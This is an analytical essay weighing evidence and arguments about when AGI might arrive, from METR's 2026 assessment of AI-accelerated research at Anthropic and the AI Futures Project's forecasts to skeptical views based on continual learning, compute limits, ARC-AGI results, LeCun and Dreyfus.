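The feedback argument is that better AI helps its developers build the next model sooner, and that model helps them even more. The mathematician I. J. Good called the extreme version an intelligence explosion in 1966, and until recently it was only a thought experiment.

Much of the current evidence comes from Anthropic's reports about itself. Its engineers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though in *When AI builds itself* Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The company also tests each new model by asking it to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic also estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research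 and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

Controlled experiments are scarcer and harder to run. In February 2026, METR (2026) called the results of its own trial with software developers unreliable because many developers had declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those whom AI helps most were probably the most likely to decline, so the modest speed-ups in the trial are likely to be underestimates. A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold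 gain. The pilot covered a single, well-defined task, though of a kind that AI companies care about.

The evidence that changed most minds came in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain it.

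Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

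Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Readers can check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR that AI is the main cause. There are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. But even a careful evaluator's judgment is weaker support than published data, especially for the 80% figure, which METR itself called a guess.

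A doubling of progress may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies something much larger. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.) The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. AI has sped up only the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
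2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute of their own. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output then needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

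Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. But squaring makes that result very sensitive to the first number. If the first number is METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same arithmetic gives about three times the labour after the second step, rather than six to nine times.

Staff reports of productivity gains are weak support on their own for the view that AGI is a few years away. When Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict test: whether the company would give up all its AI if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed. According to the post, a true fourfold gain was very unlikely, and believing in one would mean radically shorter timelines. METR's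 assessment has made such a gain easier to believe, because it is based on the models rather than on how productive people feel.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, turns these trends into dates. It uses three milestones:

- An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
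- A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could automate all white-collar work, so it is the milestone closest to AGI.

The model tracks effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Each forecaster estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the model then simulates how effective compute grows over time. As AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing which experiments to run ("research taste"), algorithms improve faster, which makes effective compute grow faster. Forecasters enter ranges for the uncertain quantities, so the model produces a range of dates.

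The first step is the hardest. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift, and a simplified version of it fits on one line. If uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, then

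months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that it would be 20 with an automated coder, and that the doubling time was five months. These numbers give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028. A forecaster who thinks that AI makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast today, but accepts the other two numbers, gets May 2029. The date therefore depends less on the present uplift than one might expect, and a good deal on the doubling time, which comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees.

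The project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. Its authors considered that the most likely year at the time, although their medians were somewhat later. By early 2026 the medians had moved later still, and then they moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
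| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later | Later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

New data explain only part of the April change. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list several new models and faster growth in METR's horizon. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a doubling time of four months, that revision alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

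The November shift was larger, and METR's assessment was its biggest single cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret that assessment to mean that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

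They used several methods, most of which gave dates in 2027. Extending the recent pace of progress linearly gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reported uplift gives mid-2028. They also selected the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match slower progress in May.

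This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost every route to it starts from data about one company. It is also awkward to keep a model that gave its latest observation such low odds. Filtering the runs makes the model match the observation but doesn't fix whatever made it wrong, and the authors say they could not reach strong conclusions about what that was. Lifland's forecast moved furthest. In August, its 80% range for the easier milestone, the automated coder, ran from June 2027 to October 2070. One heavily redacted report is weak grounds for narrowing that range so much in three months, even if the direction of the change is right.

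### What company leaders and other researchers expect

Some people inside the companies expect much the same. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X in May 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. The financial site Futunn reproduces the post. Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, report that leading AI companies expect to run AI research with no humans involved in 2027 or 2028.

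Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the practice of training chatbots on human feedback, gave a more urgent warning in a November podcast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, summarises it as a prediction of very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and a call to pause development. The prediction is about what could happen and includes no median date for AGI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

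*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 researchers, who were already discussing this path in the summer of 2025. Seventeen described the same sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then at AI research. Company and university researchers disagreed about what would follow. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because the interviewers looked for some participants through papers on self-improvement and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk. Four interviewees measured progress by the length of task AI could complete, from one or two hours that summer to projects of more than 40 hours in the future. METR's time horizon reached roughly 40 hours little more than a year later, but for software tasks rather than whole research projects.

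### From automated coding to AGI

Most of these forecasts are about AI research. To get from there to AGI, three further things have to be true.

The first is that a shortage of compute doesn't stall the research. An automated coder supplies labour, but researchers still have to test ideas on chips. In Cotra's simple model, a hundred times the labour still yields ten times the output. The real gain may be smaller. If a fifth of the work consists of waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast labour can make the research only five times as fast.

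Defenders of short timelines have two good replies. AI can get more out of existing chips by making training code more efficient, as in Anthropic's internal test. And the scarce input now often seems to be people, since Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human to respond. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how much room for acceleration remains.

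AI also has to acquire research judgement, and the evidence for that is weaker. In the median run of the filtered model, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes November tests that fit poorly with that timeline. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. One reply is that judgement is improving too, since METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below" it a year earlier. Companies can also make up for poor judgement by having AI try many more ideas, but only if compute is plentiful, because every attempt uses it.

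Finally, the gains have to reach work outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, from very different starting levels. If every field is on the same kind of curve, a low starting level only means a delay. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability the horizon implied by METR's trend is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures on its own staff's work. That gap is five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and if that continues, it is not a fixed delay.

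People who expect a fast transition answer that a superhuman AI researcher would soon close such gaps, since its job is to build better AI. That is plausible for skills that an AI can practise on a computer with quick feedback, but less convincing for jobs in which results take months to appear, because faster research doesn't make those results appear any sooner.

The definition of AGI also matters here. None of the project's milestones includes physical labour, so even if all its dates are right, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could come much later. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could also be delayed, because it has to be on the market. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view in 2025, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use.

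## The view that AGI is decades away

Many people who think AGI is possible don't expect it before the 2040s. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is among them, with a conditional date of 2050. The institute also asked the panel what might block AGI by 2040, but its summary omits the answers, so the reasons here come from individual writers. They make three main arguments: today's systems lack important abilities, progress depends on more than software, and institutions are slow to adopt new technology.

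Several of these writers have moved their estimates earlier since 2025. Two of the most quoted, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, were already giving estimates of a decade or less that year.

### Learning on the job

People usually get much better at a job in their first six months, but a language model mostly doesn't. Its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so it loses whatever it picks up in one session unless someone writes it down. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

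In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubted that AGI was close mainly because models don't learn from experience as people do. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for podcast work, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated the models five out of ten, but saw their failure to improve as the bigger problem. A human editor notices small mistakes and gradually learns what the audience likes, but users can teach a model only by giving it longer instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

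Better notes help a little, and coding tools already summarize a long session and continue from the summary. But Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would often undo a hard-won improvement after summarizing a session, because the summary left out the reason for it. Further training can also teach a model a task, but somebody has to build a practice environment for each part of the job. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

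Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that useful agents would take a decade. He was setting a high bar, since by "agent" he meant, as Willison points out, something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. The date was a hunch. *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) quotes him as saying "it just feels like a decade to me", based on about 15 years of watching how AI predictions turned out and his view that the remaining problems are solvable but difficult.

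AI company leaders disagreed about how hard continual learning would be. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence shared Patel's view, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more optimistic. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in a reply to Patel's essay that AI could learn much as people do, by noticing when something went well and adjusting. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, questioned the premise that AI has to learn the way humans do.

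Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. If so, continual learning doesn't have to come first, because automated researchers could develop it. An *AI 2027* co-author made this argument in another reply to Patel and gave even odds of humanlike learning by the end of 2028.

Events since then have weakened the argument from missing abilities. Wiblin (2026) notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding agents became very useful in December 2025 even though, as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning. Better models with more training simply made fewer mistakes at each step. Small improvements in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time, but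 raising its per-step accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 90%.

So an AI can do long projects without learning on the job, at least on software projects where the files contain most of what it needs to know. Patel had already treated software as a special case for that reason. The success of coding agents is weaker evidence about video editing, where editors rarely write down what they know about a client's taste.

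### What Karpathy and Patel think now

Karpathy changed position first. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he had gone from writing 80% of his code by hand to delegating 80% of it to agents, and then to typing almost none after December. That month, he let an agent experiment with the training code of a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut training time by 11% when he applied them to a larger model. In May, according to Fortune (2026), Karpathy joined Anthropic to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give a model its core knowledge.

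Karpathy changed position on coding agents but still saw serious weaknesses in them. The Decoder lists some of these, including building on wrong assumptions without checking them and not asking for clarification when confused. None of these statements includes a new date for AGI, so it is unclear whether Karpathy still expects it to take "a decade" or now expects it within a few years.

Patel took longer to change position but moved further. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel (2025) observed that AI companies were still training models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system close to learning like a person wouldn't need such training. Patel predicted that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years and would arrive gradually.

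By November 2026 Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives reasons that don't depend on anyone having solved continual learning:

1. In mathematics, AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. It did this through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, with little sign that it could ask deep new questions.
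2. AI research suits that style of work even better. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mostly wants a method that measurably works. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since researchers had already worked out some of the main ideas.
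3. Better AI research improves AI in general. Patel expects automated research to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year.

The third step is the weakest. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still can't do a video editor's job. Roughly six years of progress, from GPT-3 to GPT-6, made models better at almost everything without giving them the ability that Patel considered essential in 2025. Another improvement of the same size might not provide it either, however quickly it comes.

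Researchers could aim at that ability directly if they had a good way to measure it. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining such measures is most of the work of building AGI. In reply, Patel suggested several measures, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This is a good suggestion because it tests how fast a system learns instead of what it can already do. But games have scores and players can restart them thousands of times, so a system might learn new games very quickly and still be slow to learn an editor's job.

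In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) doubts the second step. Lambert agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. That will make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". As engineering gets easier, good ideas become the main constraint. Patel and Lambert disagree about whether the next major advance will come from trying many combinations of known ideas or from a kind of insight that AI has rarely shown.

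### Bottlenecks outside software

Even an AI that excelled at research would need chips, data and experiments, which it couldn't produce by reasoning alone. Ege Erdil is the best-known defender of long timelines on these grounds. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists a podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called "AGI is still 30 years away". They argued that the big advances of the past decade, such as fluent language and reasoning, had each come with a huge increase in computing power. In their view, AI would need several more advances of that size to replace remote workers, and the world can't keep increasing computing power at that rate for much longer.

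Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In that interview, he and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

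Alongside a median of 2040, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. If full automation followed soon afterwards, these figures would imply a chance of roughly 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. Patel predicted the same pattern in a 2025 essay. The computing power that companies use to train the best models had been growing more than fourfold a year, which can't continue much past 2030, so the yearly chance of AGI should fall if it hasn't arrived by then.

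A shortage of chips could slow the growth of computing power for AI. Wiblin reports that this computing power triples every year, but the number of machines that can print advanced chips grows by only about 20%. The AI industry has made up part of the difference by taking chip production away from phones, games and ordinary computers, and by 2030 there will be much less left to take. If chip output then grows by 20% a year and each year's chips do 40% more work than the last year's, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take a little over four years instead of two.

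AI would keep improving despite this large slowdown. On these assumptions, a date of 2045 makes sense only if AGI needs more than three further tenfold increases after 2030, and better algorithms would reduce the number needed. Money looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. Wiblin puts the AI industry's investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, and says it would take a similar amount of revenue each year for that investment to pay off. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to reach a combined annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year.

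Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines can accept its findings, because they mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need hard-to-get data from those fields, such as how patients respond to a drug or why a factory line keeps stopping. Tadepalli finds this plausible but isn't committed to it.

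Patel replies that AI researchers can improve data without being experts in anything else. In a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, Patel compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial examples. This is good evidence about existing text, but much weaker evidence about fields where nobody has recorded the important facts.

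Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to address this problem by building AI that needs much less data. The length of the delay depends on whether they succeed. If an AI could learn as much from ten factory breakdowns as an experienced engineer does, slow data collection would be a modest delay. If it needed ten thousand, the delay would be much longer, because extra research labour would not make breakdowns more frequent.

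Physical work adds further delay. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He expected no robot before 2028 that could help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and none before 2048 that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog. In the January 2026 scorecard, he added a prediction that robot hands in practical use would still be far worse than human hands in 2036.

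Predictions such as "not before 2048" can fail only if something arrives early. A good record on them so far therefore shows that enthusiasts were too hasty, but gives little idea of when the robots will arrive. Despite the 2040 median, Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Delays in robotics matter most for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and hardly affect AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it.

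### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates three things that people often conflate. Methods are advances such as a more capable model. Applications are the products companies build with them. Adoption is people and organisations using those products and changing their habits, staffing and rules to suit. Each can advance only so fast, at its own pace, so rapid progress in methods doesn't guarantee rapid progress in the other two.

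One of their examples is the health-records company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already spotted. Hospitals would have good reason to test such products slowly even if the models were smarter.

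Most of this argument is about when AI will affect the economy. It doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, because none of the main survey definitions of AGI requires wide adoption. In the 2025 interview, Karpathy combined the two views, expecting AGI to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't put it this way, since they doubt that AGI is a useful milestone.

But part of the argument bears on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and that an AI can acquire it only through use inside the organisation. If hospitals adopt AI slowly, AI will also be slow to learn how hospitals work. Patel made a similar argument about learning on the job, but with cause and effect reversed. Patel's 2025 essay argued that large companies were slow to use AI because the models couldn't learn like employees, not because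 managers were old-fashioned. An AI that could learn that way might spread quickly, because a company could take it on like a new employee without redesigning the work first.

Coding is the best test so far, and it supports Patel's view. Once agents became reliable enough, tens of thousands of programmers changed how they worked within weeks, and Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026. But other fields probably won't adopt agents much faster than software has, because programmers can usually test an agent's work at once and undo it if it fails, which a hospital can't do with a missed case of sepsis.

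Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to slow AI research, because AI companies are the fastest adopters of their own products. Patel cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from around $1,000 a day at the beginning of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August.

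## The view that present methods cannot reach AGI, or that nothing can

Some researchers think that larger versions of present systems will never amount to AGI, and a few argue that no machine can, so they forecast no date. Those who reject only present methods may still expect AGI in the 2030s, because somebody may find a better method by then. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp of this kind, with dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

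### The AAAI survey on scaling

The main evidence that many researchers doubt scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose presidential panel of 24 experienced researchers surveyed 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds of the respondents were at universities and a fifth were in companies. *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* (Landymore) reports that 76% said "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

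The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), and AAAI warns that this group selected itself. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 people with a particular interest in the subject.

It is also unclear what respondents took "current approaches" to include. For years, scaling had meant pretraining a bigger model on more text. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the report, said the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued about a year earlier. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models, which use extra computing time to work through a problem before answering. Developers have since relied heavily on this method and added ways for a model to keep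 its earlier reasoning and compress a long history as it works.

Respondents may well have been right if they meant pretraining alone, but companies no longer rely only on that strategy. If they meant to include reasoning models, they doubted a method that has since improved enormously. The Decoder lists weaknesses the panel saw in the systems of the time, including poor long-term planning and no structured memory of past events. Both have since become much less obvious.

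AAAI's respondents did not say that AGI is impossible. In the chapter on embodied AI, the panel sees "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines that act in the world at least as well as people do.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, has a more specific objection to scaling. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. On this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. If two programs played a new board game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, they would get the same mark on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

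Chollet's textbook, Deep Learning with Python, gives examples of skill without much intelligence. The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors, appeared so often in language models' training data that the models tended to give the standard answer even when the puzzle had been changed so that the answer no longer made sense. Developers patched such failures one at a time, and small changes to the wording could bring them back.

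The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure learning rather than stored knowledge. In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Pretraining helped surprisingly little, and language models without any extra reasoning still did badly on it in March 2026. The first large gains came from OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. Chollet was therefore right about the limits of pretraining, but a new method got round them within a few years.

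ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but when the test came out in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since more or less solved it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

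| | Standard harness | OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| What Astra keeps as it plays | Only the notes it chooses to write | Its earlier reasoning, compressed when it gets long |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Score with reasoning switched off | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Cost of the best run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features on and reasoning switched off than at maximum reasoning effort without those features. This fits the complaint in Patel's 2025 essay that models lose what they have learned, but it also suggests that engineers can fix a good part of the problem without a new kind of model.

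Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the memory features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even once it could finish the games.

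The human baseline has become easier to beat since the launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best human run on each level, which rewarded luck, and now reflects more typical play. The launch scores are therefore not strictly comparable with Astra's, but the change can hardly explain a rise from below 1% to 99.9%. An agent system called Tycho had already scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. That result is weaker evidence than Astra's because developers can study the public games in advance.

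In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that generative models carry "anthropogenic debt" because people choose the problem, give it a clear structure and supply the data, which leaves the machine only simple calculations. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bear on this objection because nobody told the model what the problem was. It had to find that out, and it invented its own shorthand to keep track of objects, rules and plans. But people still designed each game to have a discoverable goal and a solution, and nobody does that for the problems a company or an army faces.

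It is unclear whether Astra counts as intelligent by Chollet's definition. It learned the games with little practice, but the definition also takes prior experience into account, and Astra had far more of that than any person could have. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by building games that need only basic knowledge, but it can't remove habits of exploration and planning that a model acquired in training. Astra was also much less cost-efficient than people. The testers earned roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the money for Astra's best run would have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts.

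ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI. It said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Unlike Go, the games hide information and leave the player to discover the goal, as open-ended settings do. But they have no opponent looking for the model's weaknesses.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI. In early 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said nobody would reach it "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that these models lack an internal model of how the world works, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan.

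In 2022 LeCun set out an alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). While a language model predicts the next word, a JEPA system turns what it observes into a compact description and predicts the description of what comes next. If a car is approaching a junction, for example, the system can predict where the car will be without predicting how every leaf on the nearby trees will move. To plan, it predicts the results of possible actions and picks the actions whose results come closest to its goal.

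He disagrees with the AI companies more about method than about dates. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. The quoted estimate is earlier than the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

Astra's results count against the strongest version of LeCun's argument. ARC Prize describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and used them to plan several moves ahead. In a separate test where it could write code, it built tools for one maze game to find routes, handle combat, predict patrol movements and compare its predictions with what happened. This looks very much like building a world model and planning with it. LeCun could fairly reply that Astra is more than a scaled-up language model, and that a small game with exact rules is far easier to model than a kitchen.

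LeCun's argument about the senses has held up better. AAAI's panel similarly says that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. But the panel also says that a system doesn't strictly need a body to learn cause and effect. If LeCun is right about grounding, the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be weakened most, because HLMI includes physical work.

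### Tacit skill and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most researchers hoped to build it out of explicit rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human experts don't work by following rules. A good driver sees at once what matters in a traffic situation because of long practice, and because the driver has a body and needs that make some things matter more than others. If asked for the rules, the driver will come up with some, but they are a reconstruction, and a programmer could write them all down without capturing the skill.

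The central part of Dreyfus's objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because they learn from examples and nobody has to state the rules. Dreyfus recognised this but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of a human's body and needs. His argument is therefore stronger against AI built on stated rules than against AI in general.

The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do argue against AI in general. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

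1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms put mathematical models into practice.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a living body in its natural and social surroundings. Such systems keep evolving, depend on context and never settle into equilibrium.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only in part, and for limited purposes.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce the behaviour that these systems generate.

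The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many gamblers grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But if one gambler wins half the rounds and loses half, their wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the average wealth has grown about 130-fold, while the typical gambler has around half a percent of the original stake left.

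Machine learning relies on a similar match between averages. Developers minimise a model's average error on past data and trust that its error on future data will be about the same. This is safe only if the past and future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, and that good performance in training therefore does not guarantee good performance later.

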